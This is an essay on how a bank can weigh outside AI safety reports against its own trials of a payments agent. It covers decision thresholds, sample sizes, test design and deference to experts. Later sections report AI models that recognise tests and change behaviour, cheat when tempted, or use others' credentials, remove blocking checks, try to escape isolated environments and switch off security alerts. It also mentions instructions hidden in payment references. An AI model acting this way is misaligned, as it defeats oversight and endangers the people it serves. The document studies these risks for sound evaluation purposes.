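Whether to test also depends on how likely the managers already think it is that the agent is unsafe. In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further testing above the upper one, and test only in between. If the bank uses the more sensitive trial, at a cost of 0.1 million, and the delay is ignored, its thresholds are about 5% and 50%. If the chance that the agent is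 unsafe is below 5%, the bank should deploy it without a trial. Above 50%, it should decline the agent without a trial, because the expected gain from deploying it after a pass would be too small to cover the trial's cost.

That range is wide enough that people who disagree about the agent can agree to run the trial without first settling whether to deploy it. A manager who thinks the chance is 10% would deploy now, and one who thinks it is 30% would refuse. But by their own estimates, the trial is worth 0.36 million to the first and 0.38 million to the second, before costs.

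The calculation has a known bias towards too little testing. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that the bias arises because the threshold model treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, although many tests give a score and doctors can choose the cutoff. The bank's trial also produces a score, the number of wrong proposals, and the managers choose the pass mark. The trial with a sensitivity of 0.4 was worth nothing, but it would be worth 0.16 million if a stricter pass mark raised its sensitivity to 0.8 and cut its specificity to 0.5. The managers should calculate a trial's value at a few pass marks before rejecting it.

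### When to rely on the report

An organisation that lacks the expertise or access to test properly will usually run a test of low sensitivity. Suppose the bank's security team spends a week trying to make the public version of the model break into a copy of the bank's network, and fails. The model's safeguards may have made it refuse most of the requests, or the staff may have used it badly. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), an early formal model of such testing, treats a test's result as a lower bound on what AI systems can do. An inexperienced tester with a restricted model gets a very low bound, so the bank would learn almost nothing from the test.

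Buying more computing time would not solve this, because the bank would still have only "black-box" access, meaning it could only send inputs and read outputs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research which found that many rigorous audits need more access than that. Even a government testing centre can struggle, and a regional bank would do worse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that the US centre has far less staff and computing power than the big technology companies (Gold, in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*).

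Some tests can themselves cause harm, so the bank should weigh a test's risk as well as its reliability, as Pauker and Kassirer do for tests on patients. If a simulated attack on the live payments network had a 2% chance of causing an outage that cost 5 million, that risk would add 0.1 million to the test's expected cost.

When acting costs little, the threshold is so low that almost every estimate is above it. Suppose the bank could remove a tenth of the risk by closing its unused remote-access accounts, at a cost of 10,000. The threshold is 0.01 / (0.1 × 20), or 0.5%. The team's 6% and the consultant's 15% are both far above that, and a test would cost more than closing the accounts. It also helps that the bank can reopen an account if somebody complains.

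Testing first also delays the repairs. If the chance of an attack is 12% and spread evenly over a year, the repairs would save the bank 1.2 million in expected losses. A three-month test would give up a quarter of that saving, or 0.3 million, in addition to the testers' fees. Sometimes a regulator or head office sets a deadline that leaves no time for a test.

None of these reasons makes a weak report stronger. A bank that cannot test and has only a weak report should prefer the option it can most easily undo, which for decision B means leaving the agent switched off for now.

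### When to test

An organisation has the strongest case for running its own test when the risk depends on things no outsider has seen, such as its data, staff and permissions. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding should not transfer automatically to a different workflow, customer base or group of users, because a system's performance and risks change with how and where people use it.

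Other recent work reaches the same view from the buyer's side. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) notes that the usual evaluations focus on what models can do and give decision-makers little evidence about what happens once staff use, misuse or over-rely on them. *R-BED* (2026) starts from the principle that a deployment decision concerns a system rather than a model, and observes that organisations usually have to work out for themselves how to turn test results into a decision. The bank's system includes the agent's access rights, the payment records and the clerks, none of which a developer can test for it.

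Organisations do not always need a formal trial to gain local knowledge. Kalkar and colleagues accept that a developer's own testing, or compliance with existing industry rules, is sometimes enough. In their example, one firm uses a model to draft emails and another uses the same model to screen job applicants, and only the screening may need an independent evaluation. If the bank wanted the agent only to draft replies to customers, with a clerk reading each one, the managers could reasonably skip the trial.

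A test also makes sense when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they did for the two managers who put the agent's risk at 10% and 30%. The estimates then support different decisions, and a test has a good chance of showing which decision is right.

The value of a test also depends on how easily errors can be undone. Suppose the bank could reverse the agent's wrong payments within a day, so that an unsafe agent cost it 0.6 million instead of 6 million. Deploying without a test would then gain 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.68 million on average. The trial, previously worth 0.52 million, would be worth nothing, because the bank should deploy the agent even after a failed trial. In the 34 cases of failure per 100, the 16 safe agents would gain 16 million and the 18 unsafe ones would lose less than 11 million. The managers could monitor the agent in use and switch it off if it did badly.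 But payments that reach a criminal's account often can't be recovered, so the original 6 million may be more accurate.

The risk of an irreversible outcome isn't always a reason to test first. In decision A, nobody can undo the theft of customer data, and the bank remains exposed to it while waiting for a test. The managers should ask which of their options they could reverse later. They could reverse a decision to hold off on the agent, and probably a decision to start repairing the server.

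Many decisions meet conditions on both lists. The bank cannot measure the model's hacking ability, but it can find out in an afternoon whether outsiders can still reach the old server. It should rely on the report's assessment of the model's ability and run its own check on the server.

### What the developers recommend

AI developers face the reverse choice, because they already have their own tests and must decide when to bring in an outsider. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how they decide. The Forum's *Membership* page lists the AI developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

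According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessors can check whether a developer's own evaluations support its conclusions, test the model with different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. The forum considers them particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has promised extra protection. They also help when a safeguard is new, or when the subject is so specialised or classified that the developer lacks the data or knowledge. The forum thinks a limited check may be enough for a model far from any threshold.

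Much of this agrees with the arithmetic. An extra test is most useful near a threshold, where a small error could change the decision, and an organisation without expertise should get it from outside. The point about new safeguards is worth adding to the bank's list, because the clerks' supervision of the agent is a safeguard that nobody there has tried before.

The bank's thresholds follow from its own costs and losses, while a developer's are levels of capability that the developer sets. Crossing one brings the developer more work, so it has an obvious reason to be content with a result just below the threshold. The report also deals with severe harms such as biological weapons and leaves out general tests of performance, so it offers little help with local data and staff, which matter most for decision B.

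It also leaves the timing and depth of outside assessments to the developers, and says that assessors should receive only the information they need. Both conclusions are convenient for the forum's members. Kalkar and colleagues object that developers already largely control the evaluation process, but several of these critics work for evaluation organisations, so neither side is neutral.

The forum is more persuasive when it makes claims that go against its members' interests. It acknowledges that safety training often changes a model only superficially and leaves harmful abilities accessible, and that determined attackers can achieve more than developers expect. For decision A, these admissions are a good reason to take seriously the results of tests run with the safeguards off.

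### Whether buyers who check more find more

There is little evidence about what buyers do. The best-known figures come from *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate* (Renieris, Kiron and Mills, 2023), a study by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG. ("RAI" stands for responsible AI, and third-party tools are those an organisation gets from somebody else.) The 1,240 respondents represented organisations with revenues of at least $100 million, in 59 industries and 87 countries. According to BCG (2023), 51% of organisations that used seven methods to evaluate such tools found failures, compared with 24% of those that used three. A fifth of the organisations that used third-party tools did not evaluate the tools' risks at all.

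The survey cannot show that four more methods would double the bank's chance of finding a fault, because organisations chose for themselves how many methods to use. Those that chose seven may also have had more AI tools, and so more faults to find, or larger and more skilled teams that would have found the faults with three methods. Some may have added methods only because they had already had a failure. Organisations that use seven methods may also count more things as failures.

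In the same survey, organisations subject to regulations that affect their use of AI reported fewer failures than others, 32% against 38%. Regulation may have prevented failures, or these organisations may have missed more of them. It is hard to treat their low count as a sign of good practice if a high count was taken as a sign of good checking in the earlier comparison.

The survey found that 55% of AI failures come from outside tools, which Brown calls a concern in *Third-party AI tools pose increasing risks for organizations*. But more than half of the organisations surveyed used only outside tools, so about half of all failures would come from those tools even if they were no worse than tools built in-house.

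To find out whether extra methods work, a researcher could assign them to organisations at random, or plant known faults in a tool and count how many each method caught. The bank could run the planted-fault test on a small scale. It would also need to know which methods the survey counted, since they included contract clauses and supplier certification as well as reviews of the product. An organisation could use several of these methods without running the software.

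Lack of money and skill may explain why many organisations don't run their own tests. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI at Risk* collected the views of 18 experts for the same project. One of them, Philip Dawson of Armilla AI, said that many buyers conduct no assessment tailored to the tool they are buying, because they have limited resources and expertise or no policy that requires one. These opinions date from 2023, before companies used agents widely, and Dawson's firm works in this market. But the bank also has the problem he described.

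### Commissioning, sharing or repeating a test

A bank that lacks the skill to run a trial can pay somebody else to run it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) places contracted evaluations between in-house and fully independent ones on a spectrum of independence. An evaluator whom the bank pays has less reason to please the developer, but may hesitate to tell the head of payments that a project she favours should stop. The managers can reduce this problem by agreeing the pass mark and the full fee before the work starts.

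The contract should also specify what the result will cover. Kalkar and colleagues list what an evaluator ought to record, including the version of the system, its permitted uses, the people who operate it, the data and outside tools that affect its output, and anything the evaluator left out. The bank would want to know from this record whether the evaluator tested the payments agent with real payment records and the bank's own clerks, because a test without them would be another outside assessment.

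Choosing an evaluator is still difficult. A law California passed in September 2026 lets the state designate independent verification organisations, but it does not require anyone to use them. Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Kalkar and colleagues report that those audits concern catastrophic risks, so the audits are unlikely to show whether an agent can match invoices.

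Banks that plan to use the same agent could also share a test. Suppose a thorough test costs 0.6 million and has a sensitivity of only 0.7 because it uses no single bank's records. It would be worth 0.28 million to each bank, so no bank would pay for it alone. If ten banks split the cost, each pays 0.06 million and has a net gain of 0.22 million. However, each bank would prefer that the other nine pay. And if the shared test misses a fault, all ten may deploy the same faulty agent in the same month.

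A shared test suits questions that have the same answer at every bank, such as whether the agent obeys instructions a fraudster has hidden in a payment reference. Each bank would still need to check its own records and access rights. Governments already provide something like a shared test of hacking ability, though the US center concentrates on national security and public safety.

Repeating one important result is often the cheapest option. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually pick results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. Repetition often reveals errors in how the developer ran a test, or shows that a small change in the wording of the prompts alters the outcome. Reading the method alone cannot reveal mistakes that occur while a test is running. But a faithful repetition needs almost the same version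 of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, and developers may not share these. The model's answers also vary between runs, so a small difference between the original and repeated results proves little.

To choose which result to test, the managers can ask which single claim, if false, would reverse their decision. For example, the system card may state that the agent never opens files outside its task. If the bank would refuse an agent that did, testing that claim for a few days is probably more useful than testing the agent's writing style for a few weeks.

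Whoever runs the test has to decide when to stop, and running it too long can be expensive. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that a single task in some tests of AI agents uses hundreds of dollars of computing. It recommends ending tests once their results are precise enough and moving the effort to those whose results are still uncertain. The bank might stop checking ordinary invoices after a few hundred and spend the rest of the trial on held payments, which are rarer and riskier.

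*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) deals with failures that no tester has seen yet. It starts from the Good-Turing estimate, which ecologists also use to judge how many species they have missed. The estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the agent handles 600 payments and makes nine kinds of mistake, six of them only once, the chance that the next payment brings a new kind is about 6/600, or 1%. At a thousand payments a day, the clerks should expect several unfamiliar mistakes on the first day.

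Testers who recalculate this figure after every batch, and stop the first time it looks low, will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Li and colleagues therefore developed an upper limit that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than the simple Good-Turing methods they compared it with. Its basic form assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of real work, though they also extend it to other cases.

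The method counts each result as a failure or not, regardless of how much money the failure would cost. The bank should apply it only to mistakes that could lose it a lot of money, or it may spend weeks looking for trivial errors such as misspelled customer names.

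## Designing a test that adds to what the report says

A trial of the payments agent should cover what the developer's system card leaves out, mainly how the agent and the clerks together handle the bank's own payments. To avoid repeating work, the bank can ask the developer which tasks it has already tested. The US military similarly encourages developmental and operational testers to share data so that later tests build on earlier ones (GAO, *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2025).

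### The failure that would change the decision

The managers should start by writing down the result that would make them refuse the agent. For example, they could refuse it if, for at least one in every 100 payments the bank should hold, the agent proposes release and the clerk approves it. Slow replies and misspelled names wouldn't count towards that figure. A criterion like "too many mistakes" is too vague, because people will disagree afterwards about what counts.

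They should also settle the counting rules before the trial. METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol came from counting the same attempts in three ways. The bank has to decide how to count runs in which the software crashes, and whether a mistake that the clerk catches is half a failure or none. If it decides after seeing the results, the head of payments and the security department will probably each have good reasons to argue for the rule that suits them.

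### A military specification as a model

The bank can largely copy a test that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence described in March 2026. Through a programme called MYSTIC DEPOT, they asked companies for benchmarks based on government work and for an "evaluation harness", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026). The harness is software that connects to any supplier's AI system, runs it through the benchmarks and scores the results.

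ExecutiveGov reports that the offices wanted companies to identify the abilities a particular mission needs, break them into measurable tasks and put those tasks in realistic scenarios. For the bank, deciding on a held payment involves reading the payment reference, finding the invoice and comparing the account number with earlier payments. Scoring each step separately would show where the agent goes wrong, even when its final answer is right.

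The bank can take its test cases from last year's held payments, since it already knows which of them it should have released. It should draw them at random, so that neither the supplier nor a sceptical clerk can choose them. The supplier should not see them beforehand. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do better on them than their general ability would justify. Scale sells tests, so it has an interest in this argument, but the bank can withhold its cases at no cost. If the supplier needs examples to set up the agent, the bank can give it a different batch.

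A test based on an organisation's own tasks is not necessarily useful. The US Army War College gave several commercial models the oral examination its students take, with its own faculty as examiners, and no examiner failed any of them. The exercise was cheap and close to the college's work, but a test that every model passes doesn't help an organisation choose between them. It also doesn't show how the models would perform outside an examination room. *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that benchmarks need realistic environments because real decisions involve uncertainty and adversaries who hide their intentions. The bank also faces such adversaries when it deals with fraudsters.

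The defence journalist Michael Peck reports that the DIU also wanted to know whether "human-AI teams achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". To answer this for its own payments, the bank should test the clerks alone, the agent alone, and the two together. Suppose clerks working alone wrongly release 0.5% of held payments, while the agent alone would wrongly release 2%. If the clerks catch four in five of the agent's mistakes, 0.4% of payments are wrongly released and the bank is slightly better off. If they catch only half, 1% are wrongly released, twice as many as without the agent.

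Clerks may well stop checking the agent's work carefully after it has been right for weeks. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, warn that articulate recommendations encourage staff to defer too much, while staff who distrust a system work around it. The trial should therefore use the clerks who will run the agent, at their normal pace, and last long enough for the novelty to wear off, because a short, unhurried trial with enthusiastic volunteers would make the agent look safer than it is.

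Clerks can also help design the trial, because they know which payments confuse people. GAO recommends involving testers early and collecting users' feedback throughout development. It found that the Pentagon's policies for its most expensive kinds of programme largely did not require this. The bank could run 30 payments as a rehearsal, fix the problems the clerks find and then start the real trial with fresh cases.

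The DIU also required simulations of "operational stress and network degradation". The bank's equivalent is a customer database that stops responding halfway through a payment, or an invoice file that arrives a day late. The safe response is to keep holding the payment and tell a clerk. An agent that guesses when it cannot find the invoice might perform perfectly whenever the systems work. The test should also include duplicate invoices and missing references. Because the DIU wanted automated attacks on the AI system, the test should include instructions that a fraudster has hidden in a payment reference.

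The harness was to favour no supplier or type of software. If the bank compares two agents, it should test both on the same payments, with the same access to records and the same setup time. The DIU also wanted fair baselines, which companies would establish with open models. The bank could likewise run its existing matching software, or a free model, on the same payments. If the cheaper tool does as well, a high score is not a reason to buy the agent.

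The DIU gave companies less than two weeks to respond, until 24 March, and does not appear to have announced a winner or published a result for the programme since. Other demands for testing have grown since then. In July, Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that federal agencies had until 1 August to establish a classified process for benchmarking leading models. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had increased the number of AI suppliers on its most highly classified networks from one to eight without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. The Pentagon's strategy also called for adopting new models within 30 days of release. The specification is a sensible list of what to test, but there is no public evidence yet that anyone can do all of it quickly.

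### How many payments to test

Suppose the agent handles 60 held payments in the trial without a serious mistake. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. If it fails on a share p of payments, the chance of n payments without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, that is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

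To bring the limit down to 1%, the bank needs about 300 payments without a failure. If the agent fails once, the bank needs about 475 payments in total to reach the same limit. A limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 payments without a failure.

The right number also depends on the pass mark. Suppose an unsafe agent working with its clerk wrongly releases one in 100 held payments, and a safe one working with its clerk wrongly releases one in 1,000. The table uses the same probability, gain and loss for decision B as before, and its values do not subtract the cost of the trial.

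| Held payments tested | Wrong releases allowed | Unsafe agents caught | Safe agents passed | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 45% | 94% | 0.10 million |
| 230 | 0 | 90% | 79% | 0.52 million |
| 300 | 0 | 95% | 74% | 0.53 million |
| 1,000 | 0 | over 99% | 37% | 0.29 million |
| 1,000 | 3 | 99% | 98% | 0.77 million |

The trial of 60 payments would be worth roughly what the clerks' time costs. A trial of 1,000 payments that allows no mistakes is worth less than one of 300, because most safe agents will make at least one mistake in 1,000 payments. Allowing three mistakes in the 1,000-payment trial solves this and makes it worth almost as much as a perfect test.

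The managers have to choose the pass mark before they see the results. Suppose they test 230 payments, intending to allow no failures, and the agent fails twice. Somebody will point out that two failures in 230 is less than 1%. If the managers would accept up to two failures for that reason, the share of unsafe agents that pass rises from 10% to 60%.

These figures assume that the payments are a random sample and that mistakes are independent. Three hundred payments from the same ten customers contain much less information than 300 from different customers. Running one payment 300 times mainly shows how consistently the agent handles that payment.

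Even a trial of 300 payments will usually miss a failure that is rare and very expensive. Suppose the agent fails on one in 5,000 held payments, and each failure sends 2 million to a criminal. The trial has about a 6% chance of catching this. If the bank handles 3,750 held payments a year, it would lose 1.5 million a year on average, more than the agent saves. The bank would need to test about 15,000 randomly chosen payments to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

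The bank can do better if it can guess when such a failure would happen. Perhaps the agent has trouble when a supplier's account number has recently changed. If that is true of one held payment in 500, and the agent gets one in ten of those wrong, the failure occurs in one held payment in 5,000. If the bank includes 30 such cases in the trial, it has a 96% chance of seeing the failure at least once. It must then score these cases separately, because it can't use a sample with 30 of them to estimate how often they occur in ordinary work.

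A test like this only works for dangers that somebody at the bank has thought of. For the others, limiting what the agent can do may be more useful than a bigger sample. For example, if a second person must approve every payment above 50,000, the bank no longer depends on the agent and one clerk to stop a loss of 2 million.

### Recording what the bank tested

The result applies only to the version the bank tested, and a change to the instructions can matter as much as a new model. DTE&A considers fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past". The bank should record the model's version, its instructions, tools and access rights, any limit on time or computing, and the dates of the trial. It should also record which clerks took part and how many payments each handled.

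If the bank keeps the test payments, it can rerun the automated part of the trial after an update, perhaps overnight. If the new version gets six payments wrong that the old one got right, the managers can suspend it before customers notice. But they should add new payments each time, because otherwise the supplier may unintentionally improve the agent only on the old cases.

### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

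If the agent wrongly releases a payment in the trial, the bank knows that the agent can make that mistake. In the Second World War, a few test firings by American submarine crews were enough to show that their torpedoes ran too deep. A manager should still check that a failure is real, since the records may be wrong or the tested situation may be impossible in practice. If the trial finds no failures, the agent may be safe, but the sample may also have been too small or the testers may not have tried hard enough.

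*Elicitation* is the work of drawing out a model's full ability during a test, through tools, prompting, time and computing budget. Suppose 2% of the ways to word a hidden instruction would trick the agent into proposing a fraudulent payment. A security team member who tries ten wordings has an 18% chance of finding one that works, while someone who tries 150 has a 95% chance. A fraudster can keep trying for months. The bank should give its tester time, suitable software and a description of how the agent works. It should also record how many attempts the tester made, because a failure to trick the agent means little without that number.

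Weak elicitation can also make a good agent look bad. If the bank gives the agent confusing instructions or forgets to connect the invoice archive, the agent will make mistakes that it would not make in a proper installation. This lowers the trial's specificity, whereas weak elicitation that hides a bad agent's faults lowers its sensitivity. The supplier should therefore have a fair chance to set up the agent before the trial, but not during it.

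### When the agent recognises the test

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the agent can tell that it is in a trial and behaves differently as a result. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI edited models' written reasoning and found that adding or removing thoughts about being in a test changed how often the models took covert actions, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than observing that models which mention tests behave differently. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

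In the newest finding, models behaved worse in a test than in real use, although the obvious worry is that they behave better when they think somebody is watching. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, draws on a November study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models' behaviour in a test called "Respecting warnings" with similar cases from real use of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six heeded warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

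The models' reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of the real ones. But their beliefs about what the test measured seemed to matter more. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with only 22.8% for those that thought they were supposed to resist malicious instructions, presumably because the latter treated the warning as a trick.

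The study does not prove that the wrong guesses caused the failures, because a confusing case could cause both. Infobae also reports the researchers' caution that they matched test cases to real ones only approximately and used only six models. Still, the result shows that a bank could reject a sound agent because the bank's test looked like a different one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), whose contact authors work for the British government, describes both possible errors. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, or badly because it realises actions in a simulation have no consequences.

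Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In November, peralice (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a test built to tempt it to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The extra line may also have worked as a reminder to behave rather than as a clue that the situation was artificial.

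*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were in a test had limited effect on their behaviour. But a model may notice a test without saying so in its reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts using the internal activity of all six models they studied. The bank cannot inspect its supplier's model in this way, and test recognition can be a problem even for specialists. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

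For decision B, the managers probably have more reason to worry about the agent breaking rules than about it misreading invoices. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. An agent that cannot read a smudged reference will fail whether or not it knows it is in a trial, but one that opens forbidden files when nobody seems to be checking may avoid them during the trial.

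Real payments are the best protection against both errors. OpenAI found that newer models more easily notice invented data, inconsistent replies from simulated software and obstacles that seem designed to provoke them. Its paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that when researchers simulated real use instead, models suspected a test about as often as in production. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed a lot, the method predicted the new rate better than one alternative in 8 of 11 comparisons and better than another in all 4. The comparisons are few and the developer was studying its own method, but the results support using old payments rather than inventing new ones.

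The bank should keep words such as "test" and "trial" out of the agent's instructions and file names. It should also compare the trial's results with the agent's first weeks of real work. If the agent opened no unnecessary files in the trial but opens several a day afterwards, the trial was a poor guide, and the managers can switch the agent off.

### Keeping the test from causing harm

A realistic test can cause damage. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that misconfigured tests of their models' hacking abilities had reached real organisations. Specialists were responsible for those tests, so a regional bank should not assume that its own test is isolated just because a diagram shows a closed network. AISI's misconfigured router was a similar mistake with a milder result.

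Before the agent starts, a staff member should try to reach the internet, the bank's email and the live payment system from the test environment, and confirm that every attempt fails. The passwords in the test should work nowhere else. If the test includes any attack, the bank must own every target or have the owner's written permission, and it must check that invented addresses and company names do not belong to anyone real. A person who can stop the test should watch it throughout, and somebody should read the connection logs afterwards.

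A payments trial needs these checks even though nobody has asked the agent to attack anything. Infobae reports that OpenAI's adversarial audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them and tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. A clerk at the bank could easily give an instruction like the one in another OpenAI case, where a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack. The agent applied the instruction to security alerts too and switched them off.

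The safest design is to let the agent read a copy of the payment records and write its proposals to a file, with no connection that could move money. The clerks then decide on each proposal as they normally would, and the bank compares their decisions with the correct ones. The copy still contains customers' data, so the managers must check where the supplier's model runs and whether the supplier keeps the data it receives.

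Isolating a test makes it easier for the model to recognise, because sealed-off software may give odd replies or none. In the payments trial, the bank can reduce this problem by using real records and a faithful copy of the clerks' software. A simulated attack on the bank's network for decision A is harder to make convincing, because a model with realistic access to the outside world could harm somebody else. The bank should accept a less realistic test there, or leave it to specialists and rely on their report.

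## Weighing the report and the test together

Suppose an assessor's report judges the payments agent safe, but the bank's own trial suggests that it is not. The managers could adopt the assessor's verdict because it comes from specialists, or they could weigh it against what they saw in the trial. Philosophers disagree about which approach is right in general.

### Whether an expert's judgement replaces one's own

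On the *pre-emption view*, a person who recognises an authority on some question should adopt the authority's belief and stop weighing their own reasons. Linda Zagzebski developed this view from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of political authority. She writes that the authority's belief is "a reason for me to believe p that replaces my other reasons" (quoted in Jäger 2022, *Epistemic Authority*). Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, defends the *total-evidence view*, on which people should treat the expert's belief as strong evidence and add it to whatever else they know.

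The main argument for pre-emption concerns track records. Suppose the assessor is right about 90% of agents and the bank about 70%. If the bank sometimes overrules the assessor, it will usually be wrong when it does, so it can match the assessor's 90% only by always deferring to it. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time. Rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. Humans bet on green only about 75% of the time, so they are right just 62.5% of the time if the flashes follow no pattern.

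People may also weigh evidence badly because they want a particular answer. Lackey gives the example of a man who is poor at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If he weighs her judgement against his own impressions, the prejudice that makes him miss sexism may also distort how he weighs the two. Likewise, a head of payments who wants the savings from the agent can easily find reasons to discount a warning.

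But the bank needs to know how likely the agent is to be unsafe, and the track-record argument only covers which verdict is more often right. If safe and unsafe agents are equally common to begin with, 90 of every 100 agents the assessor approves are safe and 10 are unsafe. The bank's trial is right 70% of the time. If its errors are independent of the assessor's, it fails 27 of the safe agents and 7 of the unsafe ones. An agent that the assessor approves and the trial fails therefore has a 7 in 34 chance of being unsafe, or 21%. If the trial passes the agent, the chance is 3 in 66, or 4.5%.

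The bank's threshold for declining the agent was a 14.3% chance that it is unsafe. Based on the assessor's report alone, that chance is 10%, so the bank should deploy the agent. If the agent fails its trial, the chance rises above the threshold and the bank should decline it, even though the assessor is still more likely to be right than the bank. A manager who let the assessor's verdict replace the trial would keep the estimate at 10% and deploy the agent.

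Raz limited his argument to cases where no other relevant information is available, but a bank that has tested the agent on its own payments has such information. Lackey points out that people would do better to follow an authority except when they know it is wrong or its claim is highly doubtful. To apply that exception, they have to keep considering their own evidence.

Jäger discusses a reply to this kind of objection. An astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and cannot see it. Defenders of pre-emption accept that the layperson may rely on their own eyes, because anyone can check this as well as the astronomer can, so it is no longer within her special competence. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet. In the bank's case, defenders who reply this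 way concede most of what was in dispute, because the bank can check better than any institute whether the agent can read the bank's payment references.

Lackey's other, more practical objection is that someone who relies entirely on an authority stops collecting evidence, and has little left if the authority turns out to be unreliable. A bank that relied wholly on AISI would have had the same problem if the American request to withhold new models from the institute had lasted.

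The pre-emption view does contain a warning about counting evidence twice. If the assessor has already taken the bank's reason into account, adding it again gives it too much weight. The managers should therefore ask, for each of their own reasons, whether the assessor already had it.

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a rule for the reasons that the assessor did not have. A weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You should not believe 5%, and you should not ignore her either. Your probability should be the one she would have if she knew about the seeding:

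P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim, P′ is the adviser's set of probabilities and X is what you know that she does not. The rule separates an adviser's information from her judgement, so the bank can defer to the institute on what a hacking score implies and still correct it on the state of the old server. The simplest way to apply the rule is to send the assessor the missing facts and ask whether its conclusion changes.

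Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right, because anyone would stop trusting a forecaster who predicted a rain of eggplants. But *Preemptive Authority*, a defence of the pre-emption view, argues that an outrageous expert judgement may still be true. A bank that dismissed every startling claim would have dismissed AISI's December result on Zero Energy.

The rule also requires an adviser who can answer questions. Lackey describes an oncologist who tells a patient he has cancer only because a competent colleague said so. She has not seen the scans and cannot explain the diagnosis. A memo in which the bank's security department passes on the institute's conclusion has the same weakness, so the managers should take their questions to the institute.

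### How people use advice

Psychologists have measured how much people let advice change their minds. In the usual experiment, participants estimate some quantity, see another person's estimate and then give a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the gap that they close:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the bank's security team puts the chance of a successful attack at 6%, reads the consultant's estimate of 15% and settles on 8%, it has given the consultant's estimate a weight of 2/9, or about 22%. A plain average would give it a weight of 50%.

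People usually give advice too little weight. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) called this *egocentric discounting*. *Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) inferred the weights from participants' final answers and also found that they favoured their own opinions. According to *Seeking advice*, underweighting is the most consistent finding in this research. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the adviser's. The bank's managers are in the same position, because they watched the trial but only read the report.

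*Seeking advice* adds that averaging two estimates is usually the most successful strategy, but people do this in only some cases, as Soll and Larrick (2009) and others found. In the remaining cases they keep one estimate and discard the other. Averaging can be more accurate than relying on the better source alone, even when that source is clearly better. If two independent sources have typical errors of 1 and 1.5, the average of their estimates has a typical error of 0.9. This advantage lasts until the worse source's error is about 1.7 times the better one's.

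Equal weights can also be too cautious. *Context of advice* notes that when the adviser is an expert, even equal weighting is a form of egocentric discounting. If AISI's typical error in measuring hacking ability is half the bank's, and the errors are independent, AISI's estimate should get a weight of 80%.

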